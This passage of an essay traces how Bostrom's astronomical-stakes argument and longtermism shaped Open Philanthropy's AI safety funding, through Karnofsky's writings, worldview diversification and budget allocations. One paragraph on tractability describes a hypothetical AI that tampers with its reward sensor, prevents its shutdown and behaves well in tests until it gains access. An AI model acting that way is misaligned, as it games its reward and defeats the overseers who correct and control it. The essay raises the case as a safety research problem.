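# How astronomical-stakes reasoning shaped funding and priorities in AI safety

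## The argument, and how its influence could be detected

The astronomical-stakes argument in moral philosophy claims that humanity's future could hold so many lives that even a small change in the chance of securing that future outweighs most other goods. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". The argument later spread through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Members of the movement went on to fund, staff and recommend work in AI safety, which covers research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe.

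Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. For some years it filed its AI grants under the heading "Longtermism". The size of the future may have motivated those grants, but the heading doesn't prove it, because people can accept an argument, repeat it and name a budget after it while acting for other reasons. For example, someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone now alive has a reason to fund AI safety regardless of how many people might live in the far future.

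### Bostrom's argument and its arithmetic

The argument of the 2003 paper has four premises.

1. The future could be vast. If our descendants settle other star systems, or if minds can run on computers, the lives still to come outnumber those being lived today by many orders of magnitude.
2. Value adds up. A good life counts for as much in a distant millennium as it does now, and twice as many good lives are twice as good.
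3. What people do now can change the odds of reaching that future.
4. Expected value should guide choice. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed, so a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty lives is worth five lives.

If all four premises are true, slightly raising the chance of reaching the vast future is worth more than almost anything that benefits only the present generation. The third premise is empirical, and the other three can't replace it, because a future of any size gives no reason to act if nothing done today affects it.

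Bostrom began with delay in settling space rather than with danger. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose about 10¹⁴ potential lives. If computers powered by those stars ran human minds instead, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives per century, or 10²⁹ per second.

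Bostrom then argued that reducing risk matters far more than speeding up technology, even though delay alone would be a reason to hurry. Suppose the resources of the cosmos stay usable for *T* years and yield the same value each year. A delay of *d* years then loses a fraction *d/T* of the total. If *T* is a billion years and *d* is ten million, the loss is 1%. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point gains 1% of the total in expectation, so it would justify a delay of ten million years. Bostrom put the figure somewhat higher, because galaxies last for billions of years. The delays that people can influence last years or decades. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay loses one part in 100 million, while a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing everything loses one part in a thousand in expectation, which is 100,000 times as much. He concluded that a utilitarian should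 minimise existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

The size of the future cancels out of this calculation because both sides are fractions of the same total, so the result requires a long future but not a populous one. In 2003, Bostrom compared safety with speed, but a donor choosing between AI research and malaria nets needs a different comparison that includes an absolute number of lives.

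Bostrom made that comparison in 2013, in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority". If a billion people can live on Earth at a time, for a billion years, and each lives about a century, then 10¹⁶ lives are still to come. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (a probability of 10⁻⁸) is then worth 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. That estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds. With both included, his lower bound was 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He wrote that even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, lowering the risk by 10⁻¹⁸ percentage points (a probability of 10⁻²⁰) does a hundred billion times as much good as saving a billion lives.

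The last calculation contains an arithmetic error. *Help me understand this expected value calculation*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes a failed attempt to reproduce it. One per cent of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰, and multiplying that by the 10⁻²⁰ cut in risk gives 10³⁰ lives, whereas the published figure, a hundred billion times a billion, is 10²⁰. The published figure is too low by a factor of ten billion, but correcting it doesn't change the conclusion. That could be a sign that the reasoning is secure, but it might equally worry a reader that an argument about priorities can be wrong by ten orders of magnitude without anyone needing to change a decision.

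### From Parfit to strong longtermism

The idea is older than Bostrom's papers. Derek Parfit closed *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by arguing that the worst thing about a nuclear war that killed everyone would be the loss of all the lives and achievements that would have followed. He returned to the idea in 2011, writing, "What now matters most is that we avoid ending human history." Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), quotes both passages and turns the idea into a systematic case.

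Beckstead divided history into periods and made four assumptions. He assumed that how much a period adds to the value of history doesn't depend on what happens in other periods, that a period with good lives in it is better than an empty one, that it doesn't matter when a period occurs, and that the value of a gamble equals its expected value. He called the last assumption essential, because any given project will in all probability do very little to the long-term prospects of civilisation. He then gave humanity at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of lasting 100 trillion, which makes its expected future at least 10 billion years. Cutting existential risk by one in a million would therefore add 10,000 expected years, or a hundred centuries, while making the present century go twice as well would add the equivalent of one.

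Beckstead was more cautious than that ratio suggests. He said he did not have "great confidence" in his thesis. He also thought that a lasting improvement in values or institutions could make the whole future better by some fraction, so existential risk need not be the target. He did recommend reducing existential risk, partly because markets, governments and philanthropists had little incentive to do it.

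The argument also spread as people who accepted it moved between organisations. By the time the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early AI safety organisation, interviewed him for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead had been director of research at Giving What We Can and a summer analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism and had just joined the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. This makes the argument's influence harder to trace, because an argument that brings someone into a field can still have effects long after they stop citing it.

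*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gave the fullest academic statement of the argument. Ordinary longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) still defines it roughly this way. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices. Someone who supports some spending on seed banks and nuclear waste storage could accept the ordinary view and reject the strong one.

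Greaves and MacAskill took 10²⁴ as their main estimate of the expected number of future beings, with a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted one of 10¹⁴, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that digital minds never exist. Their benchmark was insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assumed a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the coming century and supposed that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. That spending would lower the absolute risk by 0.001%, so each $100 would lower it by one in a trillion. This is worth a trillion lives on the main estimate, a million on the low one and 100 on the restricted one. On the restricted estimate, further asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness both save fewer lives than bednets, at 0.00003 and 0.02 per $100 respectively.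 Of the options in the paper that are still open to a donor, only AI does better than bednets on all three estimates, so the case for it depends least on astronomical numbers.

They also attached a condition that popular versions of the argument tend to omit. "Neglectedness is crucial to the argument", they wrote in a footnote, and they were unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its output on the best long-term projects. In 2021 the world spent far less than that. By their account, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on the problem.

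A more recent dispute is about what follows from accepting the stakes. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research group Forethought, argues against Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In its main example, governments can form a strong world state that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero but makes all of future civilisation 5% less valuable. Forming the state lowers the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of what a safe future would be worth, yet Bostrom's rule favours it because it removes the extinction risk. So Bostrom's 2003 premises don't by themselves make preventing extinction or AI takeover the priority. They could as easily support work on who holds power once AI is in place, or on the legal rights of digital minds.

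### Terms that need keeping apart

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but probably not an existential one. Open Philanthropy's *Glossary of Terms* treats existential risks as a subset of global catastrophic risks. According to the glossary, the funder adopted the broader term when it renamed its "Longtermism" portfolio, because the dangers in it "could threaten the lives of many people in the near future". The glossary defines transformative AI as AI that brings a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Software that automated most scientific research would probably qualify.

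In decision theory, "fanaticism" is a neutral technical term. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some larger finite value *V* such that a chance ε of *V* (and otherwise nothing) is better than *v* for certain. Anyone who ranks options by expected value and sets no ceiling on value must accept this, because *V* can always be larger than *v*/ε. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate why this is uncomfortable with a choice between saving a thousand people for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die and save no one. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason to reject expected value in such cases.

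Funders can respond to such doubts with worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among several plausible sets of moral and methodological beliefs instead of spending it all on the one with the highest expected value. For example, a foundation might fund both malaria nets and AI safety without first deciding which does more good.

"Robust" has at least three senses in this literature, and writers slide between them.

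- **Moral robustness** means that an option looks good under many moral views. Greaves and MacAskill claim it for AI safety. If morality is about making people better off and not about making more people, preventing extinction loses most of its far-future value, since nobody exists to be worse off. But in many AI disasters a large population exists either way, and what is at stake is how well it lives.
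- **Scenario robustness** means that an option helps across many ways the world might turn out. Beckstead found existential risk reduction attractive partly for this reason: nobody needs a detailed picture of life millions of years from now to see the point of surviving until then.
- **Estimate robustness** means that a number would not move much if more were learned. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, used the word this way in 2016, in Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness".

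An option can have one of these without the others. Karnofsky's 1% figure might never change, but a donor couldn't infer from that whether a Kantian and a utilitarian should both want to act on it.

### Three accounts of the argument's influence

The numbers from 2021 can also be used to calculate how likely an AI catastrophe must be for AI safety to be as cost-effective as bednets. In this calculation, the assumption that $1 billion prevents 1% of catastrophes stays fixed, while the number of lives at stake varies.

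| Lives at stake | Chance of catastrophe at which AI safety equals bednets |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive today) | about 0.3% |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 1 in 4 million |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 in 40 billion |
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 in 40 quadrillion |

The calculation is crude because it assumes that a catastrophe kills everyone, and because the 1% is a guess for which Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence. If $1 billion achieves a tenth as much, every threshold rises tenfold and the first becomes 3%. Still, the table shows why influence is so hard to detect. Greaves and MacAskill report that experts in 2021 tended to put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI between 1% and 10%, and most of that range is above the first threshold even after it rises to 3%. A donor with such beliefs may give the same amount with or without future generations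 in mind, so the donation alone can't show whether they were a reason for it.

Three accounts of what happened are worth testing, and they come apart mainly over what people would have done had something been different.

**(A) The stakes were decisive.** On this account, funders supported AI safety because of the size of the future, and would have done so even if the probability of disaster had been tiny (the bottom row of the table). If this is right, funders and advisers should have backed AI safety early, before there was much reason to think that dangerous systems were near, and should have given the size of the future as their leading reason. A fall in the estimated risk from 10% to 0.01% should have made little difference to them. They should also have been willing to fund other long shots with comparable stakes. A cost-effectiveness model that leaves out future generations should reverse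 their ranking of causes.

**(B) The stakes were decisive, but only in combination with a substantial probability of disaster and a lack of other funders.** In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom already counted a risk as graver, other things equal, when it was fairly likely and people could change the odds. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, Karnofsky considered whether much of Open Philanthropy's approach might still follow if the chance of living in the most important century were only 0.1%, and said "I'm not really sure it does". He rested the case on "a really good chance" instead. If (B) is right, funding should have grown as estimates of the danger rose and as AI seemed closer, and funders should have moved away from projects that others had begun to pay for. In explaining their decisions, they should have written more about likelihood and neglect than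 about the size of the future. Remote risks with equally vast stakes should have received little. The future still matters under (B), because without it some of the money would have gone to global health or farm animals.

**(C) The stakes were mostly a label.** People supported AI safety because they feared for themselves and their children, found the problem absorbing, or trusted colleagues who worked on it, and their community described this work in terms of the long-term future. If so, dropping the label should change little. The same organisations should get similar grants for work described as reducing catastrophic risk, career advisers should still recommend the same jobs, and the work should still look worthwhile in models that count only people alive today.

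The accounts can be true of different people, or of the same people at different times. (A) could easily fit a philosopher in 2005, and (C) an engineer who joined an AI company in 2024. (B) and (C) are harder to tell apart than either is from (A), because under both, a high probability of disaster goes with a lot of support. They differ on whether concern for the future led anyone to choose AI over a cause they would otherwise have preferred. Continuity after a change of label is weaker support for (C) than it first appears, because grantmakers who were drawn in by the argument would probably keep making similar grants after they stopped mentioning it.

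No single kind of evidence can settle the matter. Funders' written reasons show which considerations they were prepared to defend and sometimes which probabilities they used, though people can compose a rationale after the decision and with an audience in mind. Grant records give dates and amounts, so they can be used to test whether money followed the perceived danger or the arrival of other funders, but a grant to a research group looks the same whatever the donor's motive. Career advice shows what readers were told and how advisers weighted different causes, but not how many readers acted on it for that reason. Research agendas can show whether the far future shaped the choice of technical problems, although a researcher who cares only about this century may well pick the same ones. In surveys, people report their motives directly, but the results depend on memory, self-presentation and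 who chose to answer. Message tests can establish what persuades strangers today, but not what persuaded a handful of donors in 2015. Formal arguments show what accepting the premises would commit someone to, though people often don't act accordingly. Cost-effectiveness models come closest to the missing experiment, since an analyst can remove future generations and see whether the ranking changes, but the result reflects the model's inputs and is only indirect evidence about the person who signed the grant. Comparisons before and after the movement changed its language from 2022 test the effect of the label itself, but AI capabilities, public concern and the supply of money were also changing in those years.

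## What the largest funder wrote about its reasons

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. Karnofsky wrote about AI risk for years before he made it a priority, so readers can compare his early reasons for not prioritizing it with his later reasons for doing so. He already knew Bostrom's argument about the size of the future when he gave those early reasons.

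### From sceptic to funder

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people who later became part of effective altruism. They pointed him to "Astronomical Waste" and presented work on AI as an especially important way to reduce existential risk, he recounts in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). He enjoyed the discussion but distrusted the conclusion. He thought Bostrom's roughly five-page essay was typical of a community that went from simple logic to very unusual conclusions without much investigation. When he tried such arguments on friends, they tended to say that the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

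GiveWell (2010) acknowledged on its blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and called it a shame that many people laughed the subject off. It still didn't consider the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) a strong opportunity for donors.

Two years later, Karnofsky (2012) explained why at length. The Institute hoped to work out how to give a superhuman AI "Friendly" goals, meaning goals in reasonable harmony with what humans want. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the resulting theory, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched on an all-powerful system that relied on it. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design, in which advanced AI might work as a "tool" that gives advice rather than an "agent" that acts. Google Maps, for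 example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but the driver decides whether to take it. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out not to matter. He was also unimpressed by the organisation, which had few endorsements from experts and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Some supporters of the Institute told Karnofsky that its goal was so important that even a tiny probability of success made it a good investment, despite all these objections. Karnofsky called this a form of Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so large that even a minute chance he is honest makes handing it over worthwhile in expected value. He had argued against such reasoning on Bayesian grounds in 2011, and he pointed out that the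 Institute's most prominent people rejected it too. In the same post he described reducing existential risk as a relatively high-potential cause, and he advised donors who were set on supporting it to put money into a fund and wait for better organisations.

In 2012 Karnofsky took the cause seriously but would not fund the work on offer. By Open Philanthropy's account, the main change over the next three years was in how he explained experts' silence. He had assumed that computer scientists ignored the Institute because they had good counterarguments. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked on AI, he began to suspect that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the question and had no concrete reasons for dismissing it. Karnofsky would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced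 AI, but when it came out it attracted a good deal of praise. The AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that aligning an AI's values with ours was a real problem, and Karnofsky saw no researcher use the argument about tools that he had made himself. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that researchers were not holding back a strong counterargument.

Karnofsky also changed his mind about how MIRI's supporters reasoned. For some time he had thought that Pascal's mugging was his main disagreement with most of them. After getting to know more of them, he found that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute made little or no use of such arguments. They expected to give positive reasons for thinking the important scenarios fairly probable, even if that sometimes meant only "at least 1%". This is useful testimony against account (A), on which the stakes would have been decisive even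 at tiny probabilities, and it comes from someone who had suspected the opposite. By then, however, he had personal ties to the community. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had moved from the Future of Humanity Institute to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky considered his changing social circle a relatively minor factor in his new view of the community.

By early 2015 he thought the risk was real, but he worried that he was too late. Elon Musk had given money to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, so the cause might no longer be neglected. During 2015 Open Philanthropy investigated the institute's call for research proposals, decided to help fund it, and commissioned a survey of the whole field. A funder would behave this way under account (B), where the lack of other money matters as well as the stakes.

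Karnofsky wrote this history after the decision and had an interest in presenting himself as someone who follows evidence. But the first half of the history is easy to check against the 2012 post, which contains the tool argument, the complaint about endorsements and the rejection of Pascal's mugging. He never says that a larger estimate of the future population changed his mind about AI.

### The 2016 case for AI

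In May 2016 Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for the year. This mostly meant senior staff time, because he wasn't sure he would find very large grants to make. In his essay, now on Coefficient Giving's website, he assessed the cause on the funder's three usual criteria: importance, neglectedness and tractability.

He began the case for importance with his forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Authoritarians or terrorists might misuse it, or a very capable system might cause a catastrophic accident by pursuing a goal its programmers did not intend. His rough impression was that such an accident was not very likely overall, because people would take precautions, but that it might be likely enough to matter a great deal given the stakes. He concluded that AI was an outlier in importance for a funder that worked in "an expected-value framework"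 and cared about unlikely events with very large effects.

That sounds like "Astronomical Waste", but the argument works with much lower stakes. Karnofsky compared AI with the US policy causes that Open Philanthropy had explored, and judged that its higher stakes "more than" made up for a 10% chance of being relevant in 20 years. Offsetting a 10% chance requires stakes ten times as high, or a hundred times as high if transformative AI itself had only a one-in-ten chance of going catastrophically wrong. A disaster that killed a large part of the world's present population could plausibly matter a hundred times as much as, say, a change in American land-use rules. The body of the essay contains no estimate of how many people might live in the future.

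When Karnofsky assessed how neglected the risks were, he found a few organisations focused on them. Most were connected to effective altruism, and there was little overlap between their staff and mainstream AI researchers. Musk had turned his attention to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had thought that by the time transformative AI arrived, its designers would be using methods so different that work done in 2016 would be useless. The forecast of a 10% chance within 20 years weakened that worry, so it made the problem look more solvable as well as more important. Conversations about concrete technical problems also helped. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward signal. A capable enough system could get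 the maximum reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and then preventing anyone from switching the system off. It might behave well in every test until it had the ability and access to do this. Researchers could start work on such problems straight away, and even if their solutions failed, the field would have more people who understood the risks.

Karnofsky also wrote that if the chance of transformative AI within 20 years had been negligible, he would still have made AI a focus area, but would not have given it such high priority. This leaves some room for account (A), since the long-run stakes might have been enough to make AI a focus area. But it also fits (B), because the priority he gave AI depended on how likely and how near the danger seemed.

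The essay also uses the language of robustness, which people often associate with a later period. Because nobody could know when transformative AI would come or what form it would take, he preferred to support work that "seems robustly likely to be useful", above all training more people to think about the risks. This is an appeal to scenario robustness. He did not argue that the work looked good under many moral views. He also appealed to expected value and gave no sign that he saw a tension between the two.

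He listed the "echo chamber" among his reservations, knowing that he might be hearing too much from people who agreed with him. To counter this, Open Philanthropy had invited 35 AI researchers outside its circle to talk and held 25 conversations. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected, but a few prominent researchers it thought likely to be highly sceptical had declined, so the sample probably leans towards sympathetic researchers.

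### Dividing the money among worldviews

Karnofsky believed AI was an outstanding cause, but he still had to decide how much of the budget it should get. He took up that question in *Worldview Diversification* (December 2016). A worldview, as he used the word, could include highly debatable beliefs about facts as well as about morality and method.

His first example compared campaigns to free hens from cages with malaria nets. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gained two years of life that was 25% better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. GiveWell's top charity, which gives out malaria nets, saved a year of human life for about $100. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a human's, and no good if chickens don't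 matter. Values in between rarely make the two options close, so a donor who follows their best guess will usually give everything to one of them.

The far future raises the same problem on a larger scale. Karnofsky wrote that some people would focus on it even if the arguments for doing so had a greater than 99% chance of being misguided, because the value would be so great if the arguments were right. He objected that these people seemed to leave themselves no realistic way of changing their minds. He was also uncertain about modelling expected value in the first place, and he tended to think of the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark of expected value".

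If that is so, diminishing returns favour spreading the money. He guessed that in a field like AI safety, beyond some tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose one of ten worldviews is five times as good as each of the others, and a tenth of the budget does *X* good in each of those nine. The same amount does 5*X* in the best one, so putting the whole budget there does twice that, or 10*X*. Giving each worldview a tenth does 5*X* in the best and 9*X* across the others, for a total of 14*X*, which is 40% more.

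The result depends heavily on the "five". The last column of the table below gives the share that the best worldview would receive if the donor kept moving money until the last dollar given to each worldview did equal good. This assumes that a tenfold increase in money doubles the good at every scale.

| How many times as good the best worldview is | Whole budget in the best | Equal shares | Ideal share for the best |
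|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*X* | 10*X* | 10% |
| 5 | 10*X* | 14*X* | 53% |
| 9 | 18*X* | 18*X* | 72% |
| 100 | 200*X* | 109*X* | 99% |
| 10 billion | 20 billion *X* | 10 billion *X* | practically 100% |

Splitting the budget equally is no longer better once the best worldview is nine times as good as the rest. Someone who gives the far future a 1% chance of mattering a trillion times as much is in the bottom row. Diminishing returns therefore can't prevent someone who accepts the astronomical-stakes argument from giving nearly the whole budget to the far future. The earlier judgement that the worldviews have roughly similar value does prevent this, but people who accept the argument reject that judgement. Karnofsky himself said that the calculation works only for worldviews of reasonably similar expected value.

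Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, studied how to divide its budget. In a January 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, she said that diminishing returns explain why a longtermist would fund pandemic preparedness as well as AI, but not why they would fund malaria nets. She argued that if the future is 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present, funding even a very small chance of improving it is better than buying nets, and so is saving the money until a better opportunity comes along.

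In his other main argument, which doesn't require comparing the worldviews, Karnofsky imagines that they belong to different people whose values no evidence could reconcile. These people negotiate behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knows who will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will also fund the others' favourite causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. If a tenth of the money does half the good, the rich party loses only half of what it could have achieved, and everyone else is far better off. This argument can hold even when the stakes are astronomical, because nobody has to convert one person's values into another's. But it requires a funder to treat its own uncertainty as if it were a disagreement between people, and someone who is unsure about the far future may not see why they should.

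He also had practical reasons for funding several causes. Open Philanthropy might change its mind in ten years and want staff who knew other causes. A broader range could also make it useful to more donors. And it thought its AI work would probably have no impact, so if it made only bets like that, it might never have a success by which others could judge its competence. He didn't recommend this approach to people giving $100, or even $100,000, a year.

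### The 2018 allocation

In January 2018 Open Philanthropy gave provisional figures for how it would allocate funding. Karnofsky expected to recommend that at least 50% of all available capital go to "long-termist" buckets, in which staff would judge grants by how much they improved the odds of a good long-term future. About 10% would go to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. He also wanted at least $50 million a year each for policy work and scientific research, though grants in other buckets could count towards those sums. He wanted a substantial amount for farm animals too, but had not decided how much.

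The update is the clearest evidence that the size of the future influenced this funder. Karnofsky said that he had come to put substantially more weight on the long-term view over the previous three years or so. He saw an "easily over 10%" chance that a civilisation that survived the next few hundred years would become extremely large, overwhelmingly good and much harder to destroy. He gave the same odds that he would eventually believe that preventing extinction "is worth at least a trillion times more" than a simple count of lives saved today would imply. But his intuitions still favoured helping people who will exist anyway over making it more likely that many happy people exist later.

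Multiplying a 10% chance by a trillion makes preventing extinction worth a hundred billion times what the count of present lives implies. A funder that acted on this calculation would have put practically all its money into the long-termist buckets, and Karnofsky expected that using a single metric for all grants would lead to the same result. He gave several reasons for not using a single metric.

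The most important reason concerned circularity. Some people favour near-term causes because they distrust speculative estimates about the distant future. If a funder uses an expected-value calculation to choose between causes, such an estimate will dominate the answer. Anyone who relies on the calculation is assuming what the sceptics dispute, which is why Karnofsky called the method "question-begging". A defender of expected value could reply that refusing to calculate also takes a side, since the funder still has to divide the money somehow. Karnofsky more or less conceded this. He knew of no method that would be fair both to the possibility that the sceptics were right and to the possibility that they were wrong.

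A single metric also needs an exchange rate between moral views, and the answer can depend on which unit is held fixed, even when the credences are the same. Karnofsky showed this with chickens. If a human life counts as one unit and there is a 10% chance that a chicken counts for at least 1% of that, then a chicken is worth at least 0.1% of a human in expectation, which is enough to direct most of the money to animal welfare. If a chicken counts as one unit instead, a human is worth under 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so even a modest chance of the second view favors spending on humans. Karnofsky found the first method more intuitive but had no principle for choosing it, and he expected the same problem when comparing present people with future ones.

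Karnofsky gave a different reason for the 10% allocated to straightforward charity. He said that a version of himself who had thought less about AI would instinctively distrust a funder that gave nothing to clear, proven ways of helping poor people. Other board members, including Moskovitz and Tuna, didn't generally share that reasoning, but they agreed that such an allocation was important. He thought they would probably be more nervous about deceiving themselves without it, given how ambitious the rest of the work had become. He considered less than 1% clearly too little. For 2017, the formula produced $75 million for GiveWell's top charities.

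The long-termist share was never meant to be fixed. One idea was a "fairness agreement", a bargain the worldviews' representatives might have struck before they knew the facts. The long-termist buckets would get more money if the risk of permanent collapse within a century seemed to rise above some level, and less if it seemed to fall below another. Karnofsky thought such a bargain favoured long-termism in 2018, because transformative AI might be close and few other philanthropists were paying attention. So the funder's plan for dividing its budget already included the two conditions that distinguish account (B) from account (A).

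Account (C) gets some support from a remark in parentheses, which shows that Karnofsky saw a possible near-termist case for work on catastrophic risks but wasn't relying on it. He didn't want readers to think that only future generations could justify such work. He wrote that a large enough reduction in risk could be worth paying for because of its benefits to the current generation alone, and so could be strong by near-termist standards. He also considered a version of near-termism that counts future people up to a cap of 10 to 100 times the number alive today. On the assumptions that Greaves and MacAskill later used to compare AI safety with bednets, that cap would lower the break-even chance of catastrophe from about 0.3% to between 0.03% and 0.003%. Karnofsky did not say which AI grants he expected to pass such a test.

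### Two chief executives and a train to crazy town

In 2021 Open Philanthropy divided its organisation along the same lines as its budget. It made Alexander Berger co-chief executive in charge of "Global Health and Wellbeing", which covered global health, farm animals, scientific research and criminal justice. Karnofsky kept AI, pandemics, and efforts to increase the number of people working to safeguard the long-run future. Berger's side would judge grants by how much they improved health or wellbeing, and Karnofsky's by how much they raised the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future". Karnofsky announced that the funder was dropping the name "near-termist" for Berger's portfolio because it wrongly suggested that the work placed no value on future generations. He explained that Berger's team gave more weight to evidence, precedent and track record.

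From then on, the funder officially judged AI grants by their effect on the far future. The number of future people hardly affects a choice between two AI grants, though, because a grant that raises the chance of a good future by twice as much as another is twice as good whether the future holds a trillion people or 10²⁴. The number matters when the funder decides how much money should go to AI rather than malaria, and by 2021 it made that decision at a higher level than individual grants.

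Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy, that the two sides disagreed about where the funder had an advantage. The longtermists were trying to be the best utilitarian philosophers they could be, and the near-termists the best utilitarian economists. She compared following the philosophy to riding "a train going to crazy town". The near-termists get off before the stop at which existential risk is all that matters. The longtermists stay on, but one later stop is the doomsday argument, which holds that people who find themselves very early in history should suspect that history will be short. Another is the argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. Cotra had been more willing to commit fully to "Astronomical Waste" before she thought about these arguments. They led her somewhere "weirder than I am comfortable with", and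 she became more sympathetic to people who had wanted to get off one stop earlier.

In July of the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* set out Berger's case for improving the world today in identifiable ways. He found the internal logic of many causes compelling but a little totalising. He argued that someone who puts probabilities on views about chickens and multiplies through will end up spending either everything or nothing on chickens, and he considered both answers misguided. He thought a funder could commit part of its budget to such a bet. He applied this to both animals and the far future, so he was objecting to letting any single line of reasoning determine the whole budget.

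By the time of Cotra's interview, staff were moving from the three large worldviews towards perhaps 10 or 20 buckets, each with a cost-effectiveness estimate in its own units. They also weighed less tangible considerations, including how strange the goal seemed, how soon anyone would learn whether the work was succeeding, how easily staff might be fooling themselves, and whether it felt "more like a Pascal's mugging", a kind of argument Karnofsky had rejected nine years earlier. Faster vaccine manufacturing did well on these considerations. Paying unproven people to study machine learning, in the hope that they would go into AI safety, did worse, and bunkers might do worse still. Staff would fund a project that did badly on them if its cost-effectiveness estimate was high enough to compensate.

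### Do the buckets justify the practice?

The philosopher Richard Chappell has objected that they don't. The problem is clearest for global health. Anyone whose worldview puts malaria nets first has to explain why money shouldn't go to chickens, which are far cheaper to help, or to people in the far future, who could be far more numerous. One could answer that animals have no moral weight and future people very little, but hardly anyone at Open Philanthropy seems to have believed that. In the 2018 update, Karnofsky saw little place for a human-centred view that rests on denying that animals are conscious, and by 2021 the funder had disowned the suggestion that its near-term work ignored future generations. Diversification is supposed to protect a donor who finds several worldviews plausible, so it is no reason to fund one that nobody holds. A suspicious reader might conclude that staff wanted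 to keep funding nets and constructed a worldview to justify it.

The best defense of the global-health bucket is that it insures against bad reasoning, and this defense doesn't depend on a peculiar theory of who matters. People who care about chickens and about the year 3000 can still suspect that long speculative arguments often go wrong without anyone noticing at the time. That suspicion gives them a reason to keep some money where results are visible. The 2018 definition of straightforward charity comes close to this reasoning by excluding claims that are highly exotic or carry a high risk of self-deception. Berger's emphasis on track records and the characteristics Cotra described are also consistent with it.

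The reply justifies keeping a bucket of this kind, but not any particular size for it. Karnofsky called an equal split between worldviews "blunt and unprincipled", and he based his 10% on a feeling about what would count as a serious commitment. Cotra doubted that the more intuitive approach had a rigorous philosophical defence. The percentages don't follow from a principle, but anyone who objects to them for that reason would also have to explain why the trillion in the rival calculation deserves more trust.

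### Which account the reasons fit

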